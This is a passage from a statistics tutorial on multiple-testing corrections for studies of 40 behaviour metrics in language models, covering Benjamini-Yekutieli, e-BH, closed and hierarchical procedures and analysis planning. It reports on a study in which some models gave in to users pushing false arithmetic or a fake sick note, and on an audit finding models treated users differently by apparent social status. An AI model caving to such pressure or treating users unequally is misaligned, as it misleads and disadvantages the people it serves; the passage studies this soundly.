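The bound can be exact. Suppose nothing has drifted and, for each j, there is a probability of 0.05/j that exactly j randomly chosen metrics have p-values in slice j while all the others are above 0.05. Each metric has the correct chance of landing in each slice, so every p-value is valid. But Benjamini-Hochberg reports j false findings whenever this happens, and the total chance over all j is 0.05 × 4.28, or 21 percent. The two-metric example in which the Simes test had an error rate of 7.5 percent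 follows the same pattern.

Benjamini and Yekutieli call the distribution behind this worst case bizarre and rare in practice, and describe the correction as "very often unneeded". For normally distributed statistics, Lei's worst counterexample has a false discovery rate of only 8.1 percent at a nominal 5 percent. Researchers who use Benjamini-Yekutieli lose statistical power to guard against a far larger excess.

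### When Benjamini-Yekutieli finds less than Holm

The max-statistic method found the same 15 metrics in the running example while controlling the stricter FWER. It uses the correlation in the data, whereas Benjamini-Yekutieli has to allow for every possible dependence. Redundant metrics also make Benjamini-Yekutieli more conservative. With one metric per cluster, the harmonic sum would be 2.72 and cluster C's threshold would be 0.0069. With five metrics per cluster, the threshold is 0.0044.

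When few metrics have changed, Benjamini-Yekutieli can also flag fewer metrics than Holm, even though Holm gives a stronger guarantee and is also valid under any dependence. Suppose one of the 40 p-values is 0.001 and all the others are above 0.1. Holm's first threshold is 0.00125, so Holm flags the metric. The Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold for a single finding is 0.00029, so that procedure flags nothing.

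If a single change gives a metric a z-statistic with a mean of 3, Benjamini-Yekutieli detects it about 27 percent of the time and Bonferroni about 41 percent. A permutation test needs at least eight runs per group to produce a p-value below the Benjamini-Yekutieli cutoff, which is 0.00029 in this case, and at least seven to get below the Bonferroni cutoff.

With 40 metrics, the Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold is stricter than Holm's for the first four ranks but looser from the fifth, and at rank 20 it is about 2.5 times as large. The procedure therefore suits researchers who expect many changes but cannot use maxT, for example because they have only the p-values or because their design does not allow shuffling.

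### A study of 60 language models

*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) shows how researchers choose between these procedures when studying model behaviour. Parikh sent the same scripted conversations to 60 language models from 13 vendors. In each conversation, a user pushes for something over four turns. One user insists that 5 × 9 is 54, another wants a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take, and a third wants encouragement to quit work and trade shares.

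Six LLM coders labelled whether each model held its position or gave in, and used 17 codes to describe how, such as naming the user's feelings while holding firm or warning the user while giving in. For each code, Parikh tested whether its frequency depends on the vendor, using the ten vendors with at least two models. The test statistic, η², is the share of the variation between models that differences between vendors account for. Parikh compared it with its values after shuffling the vendor labels among the models.

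Parikh corrected the 17 p-values with Benjamini-Yekutieli, reasoning that Benjamini-Hochberg assumes positive dependence, which these codes lack. Of the 136 pairs of codes, 65 were negatively correlated across the models, partly because a model that holds its position cannot also give in. The correlations ranged from −0.75 to 0.73, with a median of 0.03.

Six codes remained significant after the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, with η² between 0.43 and 0.59. Benjamini-Hochberg would have added a seventh code, for asking the user probing questions while holding firm. That code's p-value of 0.007 is below the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for seven findings, 0.021, but just above the Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold of 0.006.

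Correlations across models are more relevant here than they would be in a drift study, because the test shuffles vendor labels among models, so models correspond to a drift study's runs. These correlations do mix chance differences between models with real differences between vendors. But their signs are no evidence against positive dependence between the p-values, because η², like a two-sided test, ignores direction. A correlation of −0.75 tends to make small p-values occur together, just as one of 0.75 does.

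This does not establish PRDS either, since tests that ignore direction can violate it when some effects are real. Benjamini-Yekutieli was therefore a defensible choice, though not for the reason given. It was also unnecessary, because all six surviving p-values are 0.001 or less, below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/17 (about 0.0029). Bonferroni and Holm, which are valid under any dependence, would have kept the same six codes and also controlled the FWER.

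Parikh then repeated the tests on six new scenes with a slightly different set of 58 models. Four of the six codes again differed by vendor after correction.

| Code | First scenes: η² | New scenes: η² | Significant after correction on new scenes | New scenes with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held and named feelings | 0.59 | 0.48 | Yes | 4 of 6 |
| Held and warned | 0.55 | 0.65 | Yes | 5 of 6 |
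| Held and offered an alternative | 0.43 | 0.39 | Yes | 3 of 6 |
| Gave in and warned | 0.58 | 0.48 | Yes | 1 of 6 |
| Gave in and wrote the document | 0.56 | 0.25 | No | 1 of 3 |
| Held and cited its own nature or rules | 0.52 | 0.24 | No | 0 of 6 |

The preregistration also required a vendor difference within at least two scenes, and the first three codes in the table met this condition. The evidence is weaker for offering an alternative than for the other two. Among conversations in which the model held its position, the η² for offering an alternative was only 0.08 on the new scenes, so the vendor difference in this code mostly reflects which vendors' models hold their position at all.

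The two failures do not show that the first findings were false. Only three of the new scenes allow the requested document to be written, so there is little data. The correction limits only errors that arise from the chance allocation of models to vendors, so it offers no protection if a real vendor difference exists only in the three original scenes.

The code for asking probing questions, which Benjamini-Yekutieli had excluded, differed strongly by vendor on the new scenes (η² = 0.60, p < 0.001). But the pattern changed, with Meta's models probing more than average on the first scenes and less on the new ones. A significant η² shows only that vendors differ, so a second significant result does not mean that they differ in the same way.

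### E-values and the e-BH procedure

Benjamini-Yekutieli needs the harmonic sum because a p-value's validity doesn't restrict how the p-value varies with the number of findings. E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most one when the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds, which has no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence of a change. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that an e-value reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, by Markov's inequality.

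The likelihood ratio is a common example. Suppose researchers expect a change of about three standard errors in either direction, and the metric's statistic z is normally distributed. They can use the e-value

e = ½ × [exp(3z − 4.5) + exp(−3z − 4.5)],

which averages the likelihood ratios for a rise and a fall. At z = 3, the e-value is 45 and the two-sided p-value is 0.0027.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values, called e-BH. It finds the largest k for which the kth largest e-value is at least

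m/(qk),

and rejects the hypotheses with the k largest e-values. With 40 metrics at 5 percent, a single finding needs an e-value of 800, and a list of 20 needs 40 for each metric.

The procedure controls the FDR under any dependence, and the proof takes only a few lines. If e-BH reports R findings, each has an e-value of at least m/(qR), so 1/R is at most qe/m. Every false finding adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion. Therefore

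FDP ≤ (q/m) × (sum of the e-values of all unchanged metrics).

The expected value of this sum is at most m₀, because expected values add whatever the dependence between the e-values. The FDR is therefore at most q × m₀/m.

This robustness reduces power. A metric with z = 3 passes Benjamini-Hochberg if it is one of at least three equally strong findings. The minimum is ten for Benjamini-Yekutieli and 18 for e-BH with the e-value above. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* notes that the actual FDR of e-BH is often far below the target.

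E-values are more useful when researchers want to monitor drift as it happens. If suitably constructed, they can accumulate evidence from day to day and remain valid whenever the researchers stop. Li's monitor for changes in an LLM judge relied on this property, and *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) studies e-BH in this setting. With 40 metrics, each e-value must also remain valid when the decision to stop depends on the other 39.

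E-values also give another way to see Benjamini-Yekutieli, which is e-BH with a particular conversion of p-values. The conversion uses slices of width q/(m × hₘ) and gives a p-value in slice j the e-value m/(qj). The expected value under the null hypothesis is then

(1/hₘ) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) = 1.

In the running example, cluster C's p-value of 0.004 lies in slice 14 and becomes an e-value of 800/14, or about 57. Each finding on a list of 15 needs an e-value of at least 800/15, or about 53, so cluster C passes, as before.

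### The closure principle for the FDR

The proof for e-BH is loose because it treats each e-value separately. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) uses the e-values jointly by adapting closed testing, the method that underlies Holm's procedure.

Researchers do not know which metrics are unchanged, so they consider every possible set S of unchanged metrics. For each set they compute an e-value, such as the average of its members' e-values. (An average of e-values is always an e-value, whatever the correlation.) They may report a list of findings if, for every set S,

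e-value of S ≥ (share of the list that belongs to S)/q.

One of these sets contains exactly the metrics that did not change. The share of the list that falls in that set is the actual false discovery proportion, so this proportion is at most q times an e-value. The e-value has an expected value of at most one, so the FDR is at most q. The closed e-BH procedure reports the longest list that meets the condition.

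Xu and colleagues illustrate this with three hypotheses, e-values of 60, 39 and 11, and a level of 5 percent. Researchers can report all three effects only if each hypothesis has an e-value of at least 6.7, each pair averages at least 13.3 and all three average at least 20. For each set size, the hardest case is the set with the lowest average.

| Possible set of true null hypotheses | Average e-value | Required |
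|---|---|---|
| Third only | 11 | 6.7 |
| Second and third | 25 | 13.3 |
| All three | 36.7 | 20 |

All the conditions hold, so the closed procedure finds three effects. Ordinary e-BH has thresholds of 60, 30 and 20, so it finds the first two. The paper states that e-BH finds only one effect and narrowly misses the second. That would be correct if the second e-value were 29 instead of 39, and the closed procedure would still find all three.

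The third e-value, 11, is below the 20 required for significance in a single test at 5 percent. It is still on the list because the other two effects are strong, and one false finding would be only a third of the list.

Forty metrics have about a trillion possible sets of unchanged metrics, but a computer can check them quickly when the procedure uses averages, because only the weakest set of each kind matters. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values*, prove that at levels below 50 percent, any procedure that sometimes finds more than closed e-BH from the same e-values must either find less in other cases or lose FDR control under some form of dependence.

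### Closed BY

The same principle improves Benjamini-Yekutieli. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2026) describes closed BY, which converts p-values to e-values separately for each possible set of unchanged metrics. For a set of 25 of the 40 metrics, it uses the slices and harmonic sum for 25 tests instead of 40. Closed BY controls the FDR under any dependence and never makes fewer discoveries than Benjamini-Yekutieli.

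In the running example it finds the same 15 metrics, but cluster D comes much closer. Suppose clusters D to H are unchanged. That set has 25 members, the harmonic sum is 3.82, and cluster D could join a list of 20 with a p-value of up to

0.05 × 20/(25 × 3.82) = 0.0105.

Larger sets would have to include metrics from clusters A, B or C, whose p-values are small enough to meet the condition. So cluster D's limit rises from 0.0058 to 0.0105, but its p-value of 0.012 is still slightly too high.

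Closed BY also lets researchers choose among the lists that meet the condition after seeing the results, because the guarantee covers all those lists simultaneously. For example, they could report only the five metrics in cluster B, each of which has a p-value of 0.0013, below the Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold for five findings. Researchers who use Benjamini-Hochberg lose the guarantee if they shorten their list this way.

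### Closed BH

Benjamini-Hochberg was harder to improve. Under PRDS, its FDR is at most q × m₀/m, so if half the metrics have changed, the FDR is at most half the permitted level. Many methods estimate m₀ and loosen the thresholds accordingly, but they sometimes make fewer discoveries than Benjamini-Hochberg, and none has been proved to control the FDR under PRDS. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, June 2026) introduced closed BH, which never makes fewer discoveries than Benjamini-Hochberg and controls the FDR under PRDS or a somewhat weaker condition. When some p-values are much smaller than rejection requires, closed BH makes it easier for larger ones to pass.

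The two papers applied the closed procedures to the same well-known data sets. Three of these are similar in size to a drift study.

| Hypotheses | Level | Benjamini-Yekutieli | Closed BY | Benjamini-Hochberg | Closed BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5% | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 34 | 5% | 6 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| 50 | 5% | 12 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| 15 | 10% | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 34 | 10% | 8 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
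| 50 | 10% | 17 | 20 | 21 | 22 |

Closed BY gains more, since Benjamini-Yekutieli had more power to recover, but it still finds fewer effects than ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg in every row.

Closed BH helps little when few metrics have changed. It finds nothing if Benjamini-Hochberg finds nothing. With 40 metrics and six or fewer findings, it does no better than an older refinement that replaces 40 with 39 in the thresholds once Benjamini-Hochberg has found something. In the running example, closed BH reports the same 20 metrics, because cluster E's p-value of 0.09 is too large for the cluster to be included.

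Two-sided tests are also a problem for closed BH because they can violate PRDS. Goeman simulated 200 equally correlated normal statistics with two-sided tests at 5 percent. The weaker condition failed slightly in some settings, which would allow an FDR of up to about 5.5 percent, but the actual FDR of both procedures stayed below 5 percent in every setting.

Closed BH also replaces the original list, so researchers cannot compare the two lists and then decide to report the shorter one. *Anchored multiple testing* (Ramdas, 2026), published in October, presents a simpler alternative, Anchored-BH, that allows this choice. In its basic form, Anchored-BH runs Benjamini-Hochberg at 5 percent and again at a looser level, such as 10 percent. It keeps every finding from the stricter run and adds findings from the looser run when the closure condition permits. Anchored-BH is valid under PRDS. Neither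 it nor closed BH always finds more than the other.

Anchored-BH also increases power mainly when most of the effects are real. In a simulation with 100 independent one-sided tests, it raised power from 89.5 to 94.9 percent when 90 effects were real, but did not raise it when 10 or 50 were. A drift study in which memory changes only a few behaviours would therefore gain little from it.

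## Deciding which metrics to test together

The procedures described so far all start from a given family of 40 metrics. Researchers have to choose that family, and an error guarantee covers only the hypotheses in it.

Suppose researchers sort the 40 metrics into 20 values, ten persona traits and ten refusal categories, and apply Holm's procedure at 5 percent to each set separately. If nothing has drifted, each set has up to a 5 percent chance of a false finding, so the whole study has up to a 15 percent chance. With separate Benjamini-Hochberg corrections, the false discovery rate of the combined list can also be as high as 15 percent. If they want to make claims about the whole study, they have to treat all 40 metrics as one family or divide the 5 percent among the three sets.

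### An audit with hundreds of tests

In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) propose "situated interaction auditing", which checks whether a language model treats users differently depending on who they seem to be. They sent identical requests for advice to three models under Chilean names that suggest high or low social status, in nine domains such as employment and health. They compared the words in the responses, along with 12 metrics such as sentence length, tone and helpfulness. They applied Benjamini-Hochberg to the words that differed within each comparison, but did not correct jointly across domains, models and metrics. The 12 metrics give up to 12 × 9 × 3 = 324 tests for social status alone, and about 16 of them would have p-values below 0.05 if names made no difference.

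For this reason, they call patterns across domains descriptive. In their clearest result, GPT-4o mini gave job advice in a tone 0.48 standard deviations more positive to high-status names. With about 175 responses per group, the p-value is roughly 0.00001, so this result would survive a Bonferroni correction for all 324 tests. The same model's advantage in helpfulness, 0.26 standard deviations, would not survive it, and neither would the opposite difference in tone that they found in an older Qwen model.

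Some statisticians reject correcting for the whole family. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) argues that researchers need to control errors only for the hypotheses they formally report on, so a claim about one metric needs no correction for the other 39. Goeman replied to an earlier version of this argument that strong control supports claims about single metrics and about every group of metrics at once. The disagreement matters most when results decide which claims get attention. An uncorrected test is reasonable if a developer asked about weapons requests in advance and would report the answer either way, but not if weapons requests get attention only because they had the smallest of 40 p-values.

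### How near-copies distort the results

Even within one family, the results depend on how many metrics measure the same thing. Suppose 33 of the 40 metrics are copies of one metric whose drift Benjamini-Hochberg always detects, and the other seven are independent and unchanged. An unchanged metric is then flagged if its p-value is at most 0.05 × 34/40 = 0.0425. The chance of at least one false finding is 26 percent, but the FDR is only 0.9 percent because a single false finding would be one of 34 findings.

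If the researchers merge the copies, they have eight hypotheses, and an unchanged metric needs a p-value of at most 0.05 × 2/8 = 0.0125 to be flagged. The chance of a false finding falls to 8.5 percent, but the FDR rises to 4.4 percent because one false finding is now half of the reported findings. The next table shows the chance of at least one false finding for several methods, all at 5 percent.

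| Method | With 33 copies | Copies merged |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30% | 30% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 26% | 8.5% |
| Bonferroni | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| Holm | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Step-down maxT | 5% | 5% |

The copies lower Bonferroni's threshold, which reduces the chance of detecting a change with an average z-statistic of 3 from 60 to 41 percent. Holm avoids this loss here because it rejects the copies first, which leaves only seven metrics to test. If the copied metric had not changed, the copies would stay in the count and Holm would lose power too. Exact copies do not affect maxT in either case, and near-copies raise its cutoff only slightly.

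Copies of an unchanged metric also make Benjamini-Hochberg less likely to detect real changes. With 33 copies and seven real changes, the seven need p-values of at most 0.00875 to pass on their own. Merging the copies into one metric raises that limit to 0.044. If the copies pass by chance, they can add many false findings. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* used real and simulated DNA data with no true effects, and in a few datasets as many as 20 percent of the features were false findings.

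### Thinning the list afterwards

Testing all 40 metrics with Benjamini-Hochberg first and then keeping one representative of each cluster breaks the FDR guarantee. In the example, a list of 33 copies and one false finding shrinks to two entries, one of them false, and the FDR of the thinned list is about 14 percent. A procedure that controls FWER still does so after the list is thinned.

Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, developed a version called Focused BH that accounts for thinning. For each possible threshold t, researchers take the metrics with p-values at or below t, thin that list and count the k metrics that remain. They use the largest t for which

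mt/k ≤ q.

An unchanged metric in the example then needs a p-value of at most 0.05 × 2/40 = 0.0025 to be flagged. The guarantee requires PRDS and a thinning rule that never produces a shorter list when p-values get smaller. Keeping one metric per cluster meets the second condition.

Weighting the metrics has smaller drawbacks. *Weighted false discovery rate controlling procedures for clinical trials* describes a procedure whose threshold grows with the total weight of the findings instead of their number. Suppose the 33 copies share a total weight of 5 and each of the other seven metrics has a weight of 5, for a total of 40. If the copies are the only other findings, an unchanged metric is flagged when its p-value is at most 0.05 × (5 + 5)/40 = 0.0125, the same threshold as if the researchers had merged the copies. When the tests are independent or positively dependent, the procedure limits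 a weighted FDR, in which each finding counts in proportion to its weight.

### Averaging related metrics

The simplest way to merge related metrics is a composite score. Researchers reverse-score metrics where necessary so that a rise always means the same thing, divide each change score by its standard deviation in a pilot study, and average the results within each run. They then test the composites as the family.

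If the chance errors of k metrics all have a correlation of ρ, the composite's expected z-statistic is the members' average expected z-statistic multiplied by

√(k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

For five metrics with a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 1.29. Suppose all five have risen by two standard errors. A composite tested at 0.05/8 detects the change 44 percent of the time. If the 40 metrics are instead tested separately with a Bonferroni correction, at least one of the five is significant about 31 percent of the time, and any particular one is significant 11 percent of the time.

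But if only one of the five has changed, by three standard errors, the composite detects it 2.5 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the separate test. If rises in some metrics cancel falls in others, the average does not change. Composites therefore suit metrics that researchers expect to move together, such as refusal rates for similar requests. The FWER or FDR guarantee covers claims about the averages, not claims about which metric in a composite changed.

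### Testing groups, then the metrics within them

A global test for each group can detect opposing changes, and researchers can then test single metrics in the groups where it finds a change. They need a procedure designed for this two-stage testing. *Many phenotypes without many false discoveries* shows that controlling the FDR over all the tests does not control it for claims about groups. For example, suppose all five metrics have clearly changed in two of eight groups, and the other 30 metrics are independent and unchanged. With Benjamini-Hochberg, the FDR among metrics is 3.8 percent. If researchers say that a group has changed whenever the procedure flags at least one of its metrics, the FDR among groups is about 12.5 percent.

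Abeliuk and colleagues recommend that future audits use the method in Yekutieli's *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate-Controlling Methodology* (2008). The method has two steps when there is one layer of groups.

1. Apply Benjamini-Hochberg at level α to the p-values of the groups.
2. In each group that passes, apply Benjamini-Hochberg at level α to the metrics.

Bichat, Plassais and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Phylogenetic Information in Microbiome Differential Abundance Studies Has No Effect*, give the resulting limit on the FDR for individual metrics:

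1.44 × α × (findings + families tested)/(findings + 1).

In the running example, all metrics in a cluster have the same p-value, so the cluster's Simes p-value is also that value. At α = 5 percent, clusters A to D pass, and so do all 20 of their metrics. The researchers have tested five families (the set of clusters, then the metrics in each of the four that passed), so the limit is 1.44 × 0.05 × 25/21, or 8.6 percent. The fraction, here 25/21, is always below 2 when every group that passes yields at least one finding, so setting α to 0.05/(2 × 1.44), or 1.7 percent, keeps the limit below 5 percent. At that level, cluster D fails and the researchers report 15 metrics.

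However, this guarantee does not cover a typical drift study or Abeliuk and colleagues' audit. Lynch and Guo (2016) point out in *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* that Yekutieli's proof requires independent p-values. Metrics from the same runs are correlated, and a group's p-value comes from the same data as its members' p-values.

*Testing hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) introduces a better choice, TreeBH, which is designed for dependent tests. It also starts by applying Benjamini-Hochberg at level q to the groups. The level within each passing group is then q multiplied by the share of groups that passed. In the running example, four of eight clusters pass, so the level within them is 2.5 percent, and the researchers report all 20 metrics.

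TreeBH limits the FDR among groups to q. It also limits the expected average of the false discovery proportions in the groups that pass. Each group has the same weight in this average, so a large group of copies can't dilute a false finding in another group. The guarantee holds if the 40 p-values satisfy PRDS, the group p-values come from the Simes test and q is the same at both levels.

A stricter version handles arbitrary dependence by using harmonic sums, as Benjamini-Yekutieli does. With eight groups of five metrics, researchers multiply each group's Simes p-value by 2.28, test the groups at q/2.72 and divide the level within groups by 4.28. They report only the ten metrics in clusters A and B, compared with 15 under ordinary Benjamini-Yekutieli.

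The main advantage of hierarchical testing is that it supports claims about groups of metrics as well as individual metrics. It does not necessarily increase power. Bichat and colleagues compared hierarchical methods with plain Benjamini-Hochberg on microbiome data and found no gain in detection.

### Closed testing within groups

Researchers who want FWER control can apply closed testing to each cluster.

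1. Give each of the eight clusters an equal share of the 5 percent, or 0.625 percent.
2. For each of the 31 possible subsets of a cluster's five metrics, use that level to test the hypothesis that no metric in the subset has changed.
3. Report a change in a metric only if the tests reject all 16 subsets that contain it.
4. If all five metrics in a cluster pass, divide the 5 percent among the remaining clusters and repeat.

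The unchanged metrics in a cluster form one of its subsets, and a false finding can occur only if the test rejects that subset. The FWER is therefore at most 5 percent however the metrics are correlated, provided the subset tests are valid. With Simes tests, the researchers in the running example report the 15 metrics in clusters A, B and C. They do not report cluster D because its p-value of 0.012 is above its final threshold of 0.01 (0.05/5).

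Subset tests can also show that at least one metric in a group has changed, even when they can't show which one. Suppose three refusal categories form the whole family, with p-values of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.5. At 5 percent, Simes rejects the set of all three, because the second-smallest p-value is below 0.05 × 2/3. It also rejects the pair with the two small p-values, but not the other two pairs, so researchers can't say that any particular category has changed. They can say that at least one of the first two has. Hemerik explains that closed testing gives such a lower limit on the number of real changes for every subset, and that all the limits hold simultaneously with high probability. Researchers can therefore decide which subsets to examine after seeing the data.

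### A short primary list

If a decision depends on only a few behaviours, researchers can name the metrics for those behaviours as primary in advance and control the FWER for them alone. With five primary metrics, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, and researchers have a 66 percent chance of detecting a change with an average z-statistic of 3, instead of 41 percent.

The other 35 metrics are exploratory, and the guarantee does not cover them. If one of them shows a striking change, the researchers can report it as a lead and test it in new runs, as Parikh did with preregistered new scenes. A primary list therefore works poorly when nobody knows which metrics are likely to drift.

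### What to fix before seeing the data

Small changes to the family can produce a finding. In the running example, cluster B's p-value of 0.0013 misses the Bonferroni threshold for 40 metrics, which is 0.05/40, or 0.00125. If the researchers dropped two stable metrics after seeing the results, the threshold would rise to 0.05/38, or 0.00132, and all five metrics in cluster B would pass.

Choosing the procedure after seeing the results has a similar effect. Suppose nothing has drifted, and researchers run maxT on the 40 metrics and a separate analysis of the composites, each with a 5 percent chance of a false finding. If they report whichever gives a significant result, the chance of a false finding can reach 10 percent. They could keep it to 5 percent by planning in advance to run each analysis at 2.5 percent. If they choose between Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg by taking the longer list of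 findings, this amounts to always using Benjamini-Hochberg, and they cannot claim FWER control.

Some procedures allow certain choices after the results are known. Xu and colleagues show that their closed procedures let researchers switch from FDR to FWER control if they report a small enough set of findings. But researchers still have to choose the procedure in advance, because the switch is allowed only as part of what that procedure's proof covers.

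Researchers also have to fix the number of runs in advance. If they test one metric at 0.05, then double the number of runs and test again when the first result is not significant, the chance of a false finding is about 8 percent. They should base the groups of metrics on the study's design or a pilot, and choose the direction of each test and the test statistic before the main study.

*Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (Lazic, 2021) questions whether corrections work in practice, because scientists can choose the error rate, the tests and the method, and often analyse data repeatedly. Lazic prefers to shrink the estimates, which pulls extreme values towards the rest. Shrinkage can make effect sizes more realistic, but it does not by itself limit the error rate of a list of findings. Planning the analysis in advance addresses Lazic's objection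 more directly, because it removes most of the choices scientists can make.

### A specimen plan for 40 metrics

If researchers expect 40 metrics to form eight clusters of five, they can test the metrics and the cluster averages together, since maxT loses little power from the overlap between them.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Unit | One run, with one change score per metric |
| Design | 34 runs with memory and 34 controls, randomly assigned |
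| Family | All 40 metrics and eight cluster composites, 48 hypotheses in total |
| Direction | Two-sided for every hypothesis |
| Statistic | Welch's t, with a minimum standard error set from the pilot |
| Procedure | Step-down maxT with 9,999 shuffles and a recorded random seed |
| Level | FWER of 5 percent |
| Scoring | One judge version, transcripts in random order, human ratings to correct the judge |
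| Exploratory list | Benjamini-Hochberg at 10 percent on the 40 metrics, reported only as leads |
| Stopping | One analysis, after the last run |

By the usual normal approximation, 34 runs per group give 80 percent power to detect a change of one between-run standard deviation, even if all 48 statistics were independent. If the metrics in each cluster were identical, about 26 runs per group would be enough. Following the plan with the p-values from the running example, we report clusters A, B and C as changed and list cluster D as a lead.

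The researchers should publish the estimated change for all 48 hypotheses, with its confidence interval and adjusted p-value, whether or not it is significant. If they publish only the significant changes, readers will overestimate their size. For example, a true change of two standard errors passes the Bonferroni threshold for 40 metrics only if chance inflates the estimate, and the estimates that pass average 3.7 standard errors. The intervals also show which metrics without a significant change are stable and which the study measured too imprecisely to tell.
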